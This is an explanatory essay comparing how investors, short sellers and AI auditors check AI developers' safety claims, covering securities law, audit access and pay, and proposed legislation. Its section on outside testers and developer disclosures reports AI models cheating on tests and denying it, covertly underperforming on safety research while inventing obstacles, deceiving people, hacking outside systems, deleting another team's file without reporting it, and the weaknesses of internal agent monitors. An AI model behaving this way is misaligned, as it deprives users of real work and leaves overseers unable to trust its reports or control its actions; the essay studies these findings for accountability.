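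Courts dismiss investor lawsuits over vague promotional statements, which lawyers call puffery, because no reasonable investor would rely on them. In 2019 a federal appeals court rejected a suit over the health insurer Cigna's general statements about integrity and legal compliance. Suits over specific factual claims are much stronger. After an explosion killed 29 miners in 2010, investors sued Massey Energy, which had stressed its commitment to safety and published accident rates that the investors said were false. A judge let the case go ahead, and it settled for $265 million.

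Even a slogan can create legal problems for a company, depending on the context. After the first crash of a Boeing 737 MAX in 2018, Boeing said the plane was "as safe as any airplane that has ever flown the skies". According to the SEC, the company already knew that part of the flight-control system posed a safety problem. Boeing paid $200 million in 2022 without admitting or denying the charges.

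The phrase "we believe" gives a company only partial protection from liability. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that an opinion in a registration statement can mislead if the company leaves out facts about how it reached that opinion. A risk warning can also mislead if it describes something that has already happened as only a possibility. In 2021, an appeals court let investors sue Alphabet on this basis because the company had not disclosed a bug that exposed users' data on Google+. Alphabet later settled for $350 million. The table applies these rules to invented statements by an AI developer.

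| Statement in a share-sale document | Probable treatment |
|---|---|
| "Safety is at the heart of everything we do" | Vague promotion |
| "We tested this model for biological weapons risks before release" | Fact, and false if nobody ran the tests |
| "We believe our safeguards are effective" | Opinion, but misleading if the company left out tests in which they failed |
| "Attackers could misuse our models" | Misleading if the company left out serious misuse that had already happened |

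Anthropic states in its filing that AI companies "must invest in safety and alignment", a vague claim that would be almost impossible to sue over. It also admits that its models have become better at getting around safety techniques. This specific admission is far more useful to investors, and also safer for the company, because it describes something that has already happened.

The State of AI argues that warnings in a prospectus deserve more weight than a company's other statements about danger, because the company is legally liable for them. This is only partly right, because investors can sue over a risk that the company left out but would struggle to show that an exaggerated risk had cost them money. Careful lawyers therefore include almost everything. Speaking to Ortutay, Brian Mulberry, a strategist at Zacks, praised the transparency of such disclosures, but they give investors a long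 list of dangers with hardly any probabilities. The SEC doesn't vouch for the list, as the cover of Anthropic's prospectus makes clear.

Investors who sue can recover only their own losses, so a lawsuit does little about the harm to everyone else. Someone who paid $100 for a share in an IPO and still holds it at $130 has no loss to claim, however misleading a safety statement was. Once the lock-up ends and insiders begin selling, later buyers may also struggle to prove that their own shares came from the IPO, as Section 11 requires.

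The rules also give companies a reason to say less. Publishing detailed test results gives investors something they could later prove false, so a developer takes much less risk by publishing none. In July 2025 xAI released its Grok 4 model without a system card, the safety report developers customarily publish with a new model (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*). Musk had called AI more dangerous than nuclear weapons, but investors had no safety results to check.

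### The letter to SpaceX's investors

Shortly before SpaceX filed its prospectus in 2026, a new nonprofit called Guidelight AI Standards warned investors in a letter about "unpriced risks" at xAI, which SpaceX had acquired. Two former OpenAI employees, safety researcher Steven Adler and policy adviser Page Hedley, founded the group, and three other AI safety nonprofits signed the letter, WIRED reported.

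The letter asked SpaceX to say whether xAI would keep developing frontier models, the most advanced kind. This was unclear because SpaceX had just agreed to sell much of its AI computing capacity to Anthropic. The letter also asked for xAI to publish a safety and governance plan if it intended to continue. Adler said investors should ask how much it would cost xAI to manage the risks responsibly.

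Most of their evidence was public. Unlike its competitors, xAI hadn't published a detailed plan for limiting risks such as cyberattacks. Its chatbot Grok had brought up "white genocide" unprompted and generated thousands of sexualised images of women and children, after which at least 37 state attorneys general demanded action. The letter also cited a *Washington Post* report that only two or three people at xAI were working on safety in January. These facts support the claim that xAI had neglected safety, but they can't show how its unreleased models behave. The authors acknowledged recent improvements, including a wider agreement to let the government test models before release.

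Like an activist short seller, Guidelight collects damaging evidence from outside the company and addresses it to investors. But private donors pay for its work, and it has presented itself as an independent watchdog, not a trader, so it can investigate a problem that would hardly move the share price. Its founders also understand AI safety far better than most analysts do. However, they want stricter safety practices throughout the industry, which gives them a reason to emphasise xAI's failures, and they don't lose money if they are wrong.

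SpaceX's prospectus warned that Grok's "Spicy" and "Unhinged" modes could harm its reputation and attract regulators. The company had set aside $530 million for possible litigation losses, some possibly from complaints about Grok's images, according to *SpaceX Listed Grok's 'Spicy' Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing*. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* reports that SOC Investment Group, which advises union-affiliated pension funds, still complained to the SEC that SpaceX had left out important facts about xAI. The Council of Institutional Investors (CII, 2026) objected to SpaceX's governance and its provisions on shareholder lawsuits. Those provisions matter for safety claims because the threat of liability is weaker when it is harder for shareholders to sue.

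Even so, SpaceX ended its first trading day valued at $2.1 trillion. Investors may not have read or believed Guidelight's letter. But even if the entire $530 million were for Grok, it would be only about 0.04% of investors' $1.25 trillion valuation of the merged company in February. An investor could therefore have agreed with everything in the letter and still bought the shares.

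## How reliable are formal AI audits?

Guidelight had to build its case against xAI mostly from public evidence. In a formal AI audit, the company agrees to let an outside body see evidence it normally keeps private, and the auditor judges that evidence against stated criteria. Complete audits of leading AI developers are still rare. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) use the term only for checks of a developer's safety and security claims based on deep access to private information. They wrote in January that such auditing did not yet exist. Most outside checks are narrower tests of a single model.

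### From scope to publication

The auditor and the company first agree on the scope. "Is this company safe?" is too broad to test, but an auditor can check whether the company ran the tests its own policy requires before it released a model. A narrow scope can make a correct result misleading. Brundage and colleagues give the example of an auditor who approves a company's main product while a riskier system runs elsewhere in the company. The result can also go out of date, for example if the company loosens a safety filter a week after the audit.

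The company and the auditor then agree on what the auditor may see and for how long. Access can range from typing requests into the product to reading internal records and interviewing staff. The auditor runs tests, tries to get past the safeguards, and may repeat some of the company's own experiments. Interviews help show whether staff follow the written policies.

Auditors may need more access than originally planned. In August 2026 OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate an incident in which its agents had hacked Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. The researchers had planned to spend two days at OpenAI, but the company invited them back twice because of gaps in the data behind earlier drafts, according to a passage quoted in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong. They spent six days there in total.

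The audited company usually reads a draft of the audit before publication. It can correct mistakes, such as a test of the wrong version of a model, and mark confidential details for removal, but it can also press for softer wording. When the nonprofit METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's public post because METR had seen confidential information.

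Companies have good reasons to remove some details from audit reports. A report that explained exactly how to defeat a safeguard would help attackers, and a developer's training methods are valuable to its competitors. Unlike readers, the auditor can tell whether a cut was necessary or just convenient. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) state on the first page of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. Readers still have to trust the researchers, but that is better than having to trust OpenAI.

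### Who does the checking

Four groups do most formal AI auditing. Government institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), test some models before release under voluntary agreements. Contracted evaluators, such as METR and Apollo Research, work under private agreements with developers. Public test trackers run the same tests on many companies' models and publish the scores. The fourth group is auditors that companies hire because a law requires it. The table compares the four groups on access, competence, incentive and penalty.

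| | Access | Competence | Incentive | Penalty for being wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government institutes | Some unreleased models, if developers agree | Strong in security and weapons risks | No fees from developers, but a need for their cooperation | Damaged reputation |
| Contracted evaluators | Sometimes internal documents and staff | Strong in a few specialties | Need for future access, sometimes for fees | Damaged reputation |
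| Public trackers | Usually the same as a customer's | Depends on the quality of the tests | Publicity, and sales of other services | Damaged reputation |
| Auditors required by law | Whatever the law guarantees | Varies widely | Usually a fee from the company they audit | Possibly a lawsuit or the loss of a licence |

The penalty for mistakes is the weakest part of nearly all formal AI audits. An evaluator who wrongly declares a model safe loses no money right away and may never learn of the mistake. But evaluators who embarrass a developer could lose access to its next model, just as financial auditors who expose a fraud often lose the client.

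### What each level of access can show

An auditor needs at least black-box access, which means sending requests to a model and reading its answers without seeing how it works inside. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit should include such access because it provides concrete evidence about the actual system. The answers show what the system does, which can differ from what its developer's documents describe.

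Black-box tests can easily miss rare failures. An auditor who tries 3,000 randomly chosen requests without a single failure can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. A product that handles 100 million requests a day could still fail almost 100,000 times a day. Auditors therefore look for the requests most likely to cause failures, and they search much better if they can see inside the model.

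*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors need more than black-box access, which lets them query a model and see its outputs. Most outside evaluators had only that at the time. With white-box access, which includes the model's weights and internal calculations, an auditor can search for failures more efficiently and can retrain a copy to see whether safety training removed a dangerous ability or only hid it. The paper also recommends giving auditors other information, such as how the company trained the model and what its own tests found. Brundage and colleagues found that most evaluators still had only black-box access in December 2025.

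Their own proposal sets out four levels of assurance.

| Level | Length and access | What it can detect | What it can miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | Weeks to a few months, several versions of one model, a few documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, obvious gaps in documentation | Abilities that take more skill to bring out, any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
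| Moderate | Months, partial access to the model's internals, test logs, staff interviews | Careless practices, selective reporting of good results | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample, long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
| High | Several years, full access to models and records | Most concealment, large training runs the company didn't disclose | Very sophisticated deception, compromised hardware | Several million dollars a year |
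| Very high | Continuous, several independent teams, surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend the limited level for all frontier developers and, soon, the moderate level for the most advanced. They expected the moderate level to be practical by mid-2026 and the high level no earlier than 2027. They count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risks among the first audits at the limited level. Several of Brundage's co-authors work for METR, Apollo Research and other evaluators, which would benefit if auditing grew, but the group is frank about what audits at the lower levels can't do.

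At the two lower levels, the auditor mostly takes the company's statements at face value, so a developer that invented its test results might well pass a limited audit. Such an audit is much better at catching honest mistakes than deliberate deception.

Large developers can afford to move beyond the lower levels. At the rate of its third-quarter revenue, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes. Secrecy and the state of audit methods are bigger obstacles. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) objects that the third-party audits in OpenAI's proposed federal framework depend on methods that don't exist yet.

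### Who chooses and pays the auditor

In most cases, the developer chooses the evaluator and negotiates a private contract. METR doesn't accept payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it has used free access to their models. According to SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations*, OpenAI also didn't pay the researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident, because of the researchers' own policy. Commenters on LessWrong still questioned the researchers' independence, since OpenAI could remove material from the report and decide how long they stayed. Even an unpaid evaluator isn't fully independent if it will want access to the developer's models again.

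Payments to an evaluator do more harm when they are hidden. In November 2024 the research group Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, without disclosing that OpenAI had paid for it. The funding became public that December, when OpenAI announced a record score on it. OpenAI had access to many of the problems and solutions. Epoch said OpenAI had agreed not to train its models on them, but anyone comparing companies' scores needed to know about the arrangement.

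The best evidence on whether it matters who pays auditors comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with 473 factories. For a random half, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other inspectors recheck some of their readings. In the second year, the researchers also paid these auditors more for accurate reports.

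Under the old system, auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. Auditors in the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit, and their factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the central fund.

AI developers could pay into a similar fund, and an independent body could assign the auditors. But rechecking an auditor's work would be much harder than measuring the smoke from a chimney a second time, because two competent testers can disagree in good faith about whether a model is safe enough to release.

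Brundage and colleagues want progress towards other ways of paying auditors by the end of 2026. They also want audit firms to avoid depending on any single client for much of their revenue. Other professions often treat 10% or 15% from one client as a warning sign. Staying below those levels would be difficult with so few frontier developers, since a firm whose only income was equal fees from six of them would get 17% of its revenue from each. Many of the best-qualified people also own shares in these companies. Brundage and colleagues would let them assist with an audit if they disclosed their shares, but not lead it.

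### What outside testers have found

*Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, July 2026) reports that AISI caught all five models it examined breaking the rules of cybersecurity tests, for instance by searching the internet for existing answers. Most wouldn't admit it when asked. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026) reports that GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 67 of 475 runs, or 14.1%, and that Claude Mythos Preview had the lowest rate, at 7.8%. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was 12.6%, but the gap between it and GPT-5.4 means little, because chance alone can easily move a rate by three percentage points over 475 runs. Cheating also matters for audits in general, because a model that cheats on a test can appear more capable than it is. AISI says its staff check for this by hand before they publish a result.

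The safety company Gray Swan found much larger differences. In early December 2026 it launched a public tracker that includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios across 11 simulated environments, with five attempts at each variant. An agent cheats if, for example, it tampers with the scoring system or crosses a boundary it should respect. One agent, asked to free up storage space, deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report it.

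OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 both scored 4.1%, while Grok 4.7 reached 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists another Google model, Gemini 4 Neon, at 8.0%, so a model's developer is a poor guide to its behaviour.

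Each score is an average over the 25 scenarios. A model that cheated in a fifth of its runs in one scenario, and never in the others, would also score 0.8%. A business whose work resembled that one scenario would see much more cheating than the average. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they don't end up in training data, but this makes the test harder for outsiders to check. It has also run testing competitions that AI developers sponsored, which is a potential conflict of interest but doesn't make the scores wrong.

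The safest model on one test can do badly on another. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't know a fact. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, which performed best on Gray Swan's test, guessed on 59% of the questions it couldn't answer correctly. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon.

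Artificial Analysis's "hallucination rate" measures how often a model guesses wrongly on the questions it can't answer, not how often it is wrong overall. Suppose one model can answer 900 of 1,000 questions and guesses wrongly on 59 of the other 100, while a second can answer only 400 and guesses wrongly on 66 of the other 600. The first has a rate of 59% and the second a rate of 11%, because the second is better at recognising what it doesn't know, yet the first gives fewer wrong answers. A company that advertised only its hallucination rate or only its number of wrong answers would be telling the truth but leaving out something important.

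Evaluators with more access have looked at the developers' own use of AI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* combined METR's tests with information from four developers and concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started running without human knowledge or permission. Rein and Kaufman (2026), in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, reported several weaknesses in how OpenAI monitors its own agents. OpenAI says it has fixed them, but METR hasn't checked the fixes, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026).

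Some audit findings have changed what a developer did. In 2025 Apollo Research tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 and advised Anthropic not to release it, even internally, because it deceived people so often. Anthropic published the advice and said it had largely fixed the problem before the release. But in early 2026 Apollo gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo doubted it could learn much without many more experiments, because the model so often remarked that it was being tested.

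### What only the developer could report

Some of the most worrying findings came from developers. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* disclosed that its GPT-6 Astra model sometimes did worse work on safety research without saying so. Staff had seen it abandon solutions that worked and invent obstacles. OpenAI then gave it matched coding tasks, described either as research on making AI more capable or as safety research. The model completed about 16% of the graded items under the first description and about 10% under the second. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed almost no gap.

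OpenAI's own monitoring mostly missed the behaviour. An outside auditor with three weeks and a standard set of tests would have had little reason to look for it, because the first clues came from people who used the model every day. OpenAI's admission is fairly credible because it hurts the company's image. But OpenAI chose what to disclose and when, and outsiders can't count the problems that developers found but didn't disclose.

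After a developer discloses a problem, outsiders can check its reasoning. OpenAI reported that it had accidentally graded some models' written reasoning during training, which could teach a model to hide its thinking. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis of the consequences. It also argued that developers should routinely ask outsiders whether their evidence supports their claims about risk. Such a review can catch a weak argument, but it offers little protection if the company leaves out important data.

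### Audits that showed little

New York City has one of the oldest laws that require audits of AI. Since July 2023, employers who rely heavily on an automated tool to choose whom to hire or promote have needed a yearly bias audit by an independent auditor, and must publish a summary. The main measure is the impact ratio, which compares how often the tool selects people from different groups:

impact ratio = a group's selection rate ÷ the highest selection rate of any group

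If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law doesn't set a minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a very low one and keep using the tool. The audit also doesn't have to check whether the tool picks people who are good at the job.

Few employers published the bias audits that New York City's Local Law 144 requires for some automated hiring tools. For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports. The other employers weren't necessarily breaking the law, because it covers only tools that play a large part in the decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs do. An outsider can't tell an employer that ignored the law from one that doesn't use such a tool.

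Enforcement was weak too. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that New York City's consumer protection agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one that didn't comply. The Comptroller's auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations.

Companies can also exaggerate what an audit found. In 2021 HireVue, which sells software for assessing job applicants, advertised an outside audit as evidence that its assessments were fair. Alex Engler, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, read the report and objected that it covered only one narrow use of the software. The audit hadn't examined the facial analysis that critics complained about most. HireVue required anyone downloading the report to agree to restrictions on sharing it, so few people were likely to notice how it differed from the company's claims.

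These cases don't show how often AI audits are wrong. No study appears to have checked the findings of a large group of AI audits against later events, as Appel and Fos did with short sellers' allegations. There are few audits to study, and many of the reports are private. Companies also update their models so often that an accurate audit can be out of date within a month.

A simple success rate could be misleading. Suppose 10 of 100 models have a serious flaw. An auditor who approved all 100 without looking would be right 90% of the time. A useful study would have to report how many of the 10 flawed models the auditor caught and how many of the other 90 it wrongly flagged. For now, the closest thing to confirmation that an evaluator was right is a developer's decision to fix what the evaluator found. Brundage and colleagues report that developers made such fixes before release, after the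 UK and US government institutes tested their models. A fix is good evidence that the flaw was real, but it doesn't show how many flaws the testers missed.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them for serious risks, but it doesn't generally require them to hire an outside auditor. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, calls for independent evaluators. A company can skip them if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it can't find anyone qualified. Since August 2026 the European Commission has had the power to demand access to a model, appoint independent experts to examine it, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

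California's law, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new model, they must also report to what extent they used outside evaluators, but they don't have to use any. An earlier draft required yearly audits, but lawmakers removed that requirement before the bill passed. The law does prohibit false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

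DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) compares this law with similar ones from New York and Illinois, and finds that only Illinois's requires third-party audits. As of June, when DLA Piper was writing, the Illinois governor was expected to sign it. According to IAPP's *A view from DC*, the audit requirement was the feature that a federal proposal then built on.

That proposal became the FRONTIER Act, which members of both parties introduced in Congress on July 23, 2026, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). It went to two House committees and doesn't appear to have moved since. The text of US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) provides for two separate checks:

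| | Compliance audit | Independent verification |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs it | Developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending over three years |
| Question | Does the company follow its own safety framework? | Is the framework good enough, and does the company control the risks? |
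| Who does it | A qualified auditor with no financial interest in the company | An organisation with a government licence |
| How often | Every year | At least every six months |
| Who gets the report | The company, which publishes a redacted copy within 30 days | The government and the company at the same time |

A company with a weak framework could easily pass the compliance audit, because it would have few commitments to keep. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act is Congress's best* praises the bill for adding a check on whether the framework is adequate. Sending the report on that check to the government and the company at the same time would also make it harder for the company to negotiate a softer version first.

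Other parts of the bill would leave existing problems in place. The company would still choose its compliance auditor, and could pay it as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. It would also choose its verifier from those licensed. Verifiers would have to decide whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and two honest experts could reach opposite answers about the same model. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

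The bill would, however, require the government to revoke a verifier's licence if a model it had verified turned out to lack acceptable risk controls. The verifier could keep its licence by showing that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. These rules would discourage verifiers from approving models carelessly. They would also encourage verifiers to report every conceivable deficiency, much as lawyers list every conceivable risk in a prospectus.

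## Which claims are better checked by auditors, and which by investors?

An AI auditor can read a developer's test records, but usually only if the developer agrees. A short seller doesn't need permission but has to work without the records. An analyst can question managers, who may stop answering after the analyst publishes a critical report. The table describes a typical member of each group.

| | Sell-side analyst | Activist short seller | Formal AI auditor |
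|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Public information, managers, some customers | Public information, customers, former employees | Internal records and models, as far as the contract allows |
| Skill | Accounts and forecasting | Accounts and investigation | AI testing and security |
| Who pays | A bank or broker | The short seller's own trades, or a partner fund | Usually the developer, sometimes donors or a government |
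| Who picks the target | The analyst's employer | The short seller | Usually the developer |
| Direction of bias | Too favourable | Too critical | Probably too favourable |
| Penalty for error | Small if other analysts were wrong too | Trading losses, lawsuits | Mostly a damaged reputation |
| Speed | Days | Weeks or months | Weeks to years |
| Publicity | Clients, then the press | Everyone | Often a redacted report, sometimes none |

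The choice of target matters most when a company is dishonest. A developer with something to hide can decline a voluntary audit or look for a lenient auditor, but short sellers look for such companies and can bet against them if they can borrow the shares. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw negative conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason. That would help once an audit has begun, but not if the company never agrees to one.

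Auditors' advantage in access has grown since September 2026, when several developers promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Short sellers can't legally get comparable access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive access similar to an employee's, and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture will also work inside Anthropic, where they can watch a model develop during training and talk to the staff who make decisions about it, according to the company's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026).

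Even so, people inside a company can miss serious problems. *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026) describes how Anthropic's models broke into three outside companies after a contractor accidentally connected a test environment to the internet. Anthropic discovered this only months later, when OpenAI's Hugging Face incident prompted it to review its records. An embedded evaluator might also have missed the break-ins.

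Analysts and auditors are probably biased in the same direction, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Readers learn more when evaluators go against their own interests, for example when a short seller praises a target's product. Short sellers are best at publicizing allegations because they earn nothing until other investors hear them, whereas auditors get paid even if nobody reads their report.

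### Three claims, three evaluators

Suppose a listed AI developer makes the three claims below. The costs are rough illustrations based mainly on staff time.

| Claim | Evaluator | Cost | Likeliest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Our AI serves 500 paying customers" | Analyst | $5,000 | Accepting a count that includes free trials |
| | Short seller | $100,000 | Assuming that customers who won't talk don't exist |
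| | Auditor | $30,000 | Missing customers that the company's owners secretly control |
| "Our model completes a day's skilled work unaided" | Analyst | $5,000 | Trusting a demonstration or leaderboard |
| | Short seller | $60,000 | Choosing tasks that the model does badly |
| | Auditor | $300,000 or more | Testing tasks unlike customers' real work |
| "Our model cannot help build a biological weapon" | Analyst | $1,000 | Treating the company's own report as proof |
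| | Short seller | $200,000 | Mistaking an alarming answer for useful help |
| | Auditor | $1 million or more | Missing a real danger |

An analyst can check a company's claim to have 500 paying customers by dividing its revenue by 500, comparing the result with its prices, and calling a dozen customers. But the company will probably supply the names. A short seller finds customers independently, for instance through former sales staff, and can check whether several of them share an address or an owner.

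An auditor can pick 30 names at random from the full customer list and match each to a contract and a bank payment. If 50 of 500 customers were fake, the sample would have a 96% chance of including at least one. If only five were fake, the chance would be 27%, but an exaggeration of 1% would hardly matter to investors. The auditor is the best choice because the check is cheap and needs no new methods. However, customer counts often appear outside the part of an annual report that financial auditors examine, so someone has to request the check. Short sellers are still useful when a company deceives its auditor too.

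The claim that a model can do a day's skilled work could mean several things. METR publishes "time horizons", which AI Engineer's *AI evaluation and safety research* defines as the length of task, in human expert time, that an AI agent should complete with a stated probability. A model with an eight-hour horizon at 50% would fail about half of the tasks that take an expert eight hours. The horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the model can work alone, and the model might finish such a task in twenty minutes. A developer could truthfully cite this result to a customer who takes it to mean that the model is as dependable as a reliable employee.

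Anyone with a subscription to the model can run a fair test. Paying experts $100 an hour to do 50 eight-hour tasks for comparison would cost $40,000, and paying them to spend two hours grading each of the model's attempts would add $10,000. If the model completed 30 of the 50 tasks, its success rate would be 60%, give or take about 14 percentage points. A short seller could afford this but would be tempted to publish only the failures. Publishing all 50 tasks and results would largely solve that problem.

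Outsiders have more trouble checking whether an AI worked unaided. At Presto and Nate, people were doing work that the companies credited to AI, and an auditor with access to the logs could have seen this quickly. Logs also show how many attempts a success took. A model that succeeds on 20% of attempts has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten, so a single successful demonstration is weak evidence of reliability. Investors can test a model's ability about as well as auditors can, but they need an auditor to check how the company got its own results.

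Nobody can prove that a model cannot help someone build a biological weapon, because nobody can try every request. An auditor could support a narrower claim, for example that specialists spent three months trying to get past the safeguards and obtained no useful help. In one kind of test, beginners attempt a harmless laboratory task that needs similar skills. Half of them can use the model, and the others have only the internet.

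Suppose 10 of 50 people with the model succeed, compared with 5 of 50 without it. The success rate has doubled, but chance could easily explain a gap that small. An auditor might correctly report "no statistically significant effect", but investors might mistake this for proof of safety. A larger trial would be more reliable but would cost more.

A short seller could also try to defeat the safeguards, but publishing a successful method might help an attacker, and withholding it would prevent readers from checking the allegation. The finding might also barely move the share price, for reasons discussed earlier. Analysts can do little beyond asking the company which tests it ran. Auditors should check this claim, preferably with help from government specialists who know which information is dangerous.

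### Putting test results in audited filings

Some proposals would combine auditors' access with investors' freedom to act on bad news. For example, a listed developer could publish its safety test results in its annual report after an outside auditor had checked them. Investors could then compare companies, and a company that reported false results could face the same kind of lawsuits as one that published false accounts.

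Audits of financial controls are a close parallel. Since 2004, auditors of larger US companies have had to assess the controls meant to prevent accounting errors. Sarah Rice and David Weber studied companies that had weak controls when they made errors they later corrected, and found that only a minority had reported the weaknesses at the time. An audited safety section would probably also miss many problems, though it would be better than an unaudited one.

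The bigger difficulty is that frontier AI has no universally accepted audit criteria, as Brundage and colleagues note, whereas financial auditors apply detailed rules. An auditor could confirm that a model gave dangerous answers to 3% of requests, but not that 3% was acceptable. Companies would also have a reason to choose easy tests. Regulators could begin by requiring companies to report simple facts, such as which version of the model they tested, how many attempts they made, and which planned tests they skipped.

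### Publishing findings that investors can use

Auditors could also publish their conclusions directly. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators take a developer's specific safety claims, try to verify or disprove them, and report the results publicly. METR has already done something similar. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR responded in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." This gives investors a precise question to ask, though it doesn't mean that the risk was high.

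Investors respond to auditors' financial warnings, but slowly. An auditor that doubts a company can survive another year must say so in its report. Asad Kausar, Richard Taffler and Christine Tan found that US companies' shares lagged by about 14% in the year after a first warning. Bankruptcy hurts shareholders directly, but much of the harm from an unsafe model would fall on others.

An auditor could also lose its access after a harsh finding. Anthropic was private when METR criticised its report, so it had no public share price to fall. A developer may be less willing to grant access after a review takes $50 billion off its market value. A law could require developers to grant it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive proposes principles for AI legislation that include auditing and embedded evaluators with employee-like access, according to *On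 Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

### Paying outside researchers for tips

The SEC's whistleblower awards are already open to outsiders. Business Law Today's *It's All in the Footnotes* explains that a tip must give the SEC new information and come from the whistleblower's "independent knowledge" or "independent analysis." The analysis can use public material if it reveals something that isn't generally known. A researcher who proved that a developer had invented its published test scores could therefore qualify.

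In the 2024 financial year, 38% of award recipients were from outside the company concerned, according to Better Markets (2025). People can also earn awards for exposing private companies that lie to their investors, which short sellers generally can't profit from doing. But cases with small penalties don't qualify, so exposing Delphia or Presto would not have earned anyone an award.

Lawyers disagree about whether a short seller should collect a whistleblower award as well as a trading profit. *SEC Urged To Rethink Whistleblower Awards To Short-Sellers* (Corso, 2024) reports that a University of Kansas law professor wants the SEC to reconsider such awards. Hornblower (2011) argued that the agency shouldn't discourage hedge funds and should let them "double-dip". Hornblower has the better argument for expensive investigations, since an award may take years or never arrive. But the SEC should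 still require short sellers to disclose their trades to the agency so it can look for manipulation.

SEC whistleblower awards can't make the SEC responsible for AI safety. If a developer openly warned investors that its model might help terrorists, it could be reckless without misleading anyone. Embedded evaluators may also struggle to qualify for awards, because the SEC restricts when people can be rewarded for reporting violations they learned of while doing a company's compliance or internal audit work. Without that restriction, an auditor might hold problems back to collect an award instead of reporting them to the company.

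### Making auditors liable

If investors or victims could sue a careless auditor, the auditor would have a stronger reason to check carefully. Michael Firth, Phyllis Mo and Raymond Wong compared Chinese audit firms whose partners faced unlimited personal liability with firms whose partners didn't. The partners with unlimited liability were more likely to issue critical opinions, which could reflect better work or excessive caution. Brundage and colleagues cite evidence from financial auditing that requiring the lead auditor to sign the report improves results, which would be a much easier reform.

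Unlimited liability could drive good evaluators out of the field. According to AI Engineer, METR reported raising about $71 million in funding commitments in six months, and a single $100 million judgment would exceed that. Large accounting firms could survive such a judgment, but they have less experience testing frontier models. The evaluators who stayed might also add so many caveats to their reports that nobody could use the reports.

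A cap on damages, except for auditors who knowingly lie, would make the risk manageable. Brundage and colleagues also recommend legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow established practices, designed so that victims still have someone to sue.

### Letting insurers price the risk

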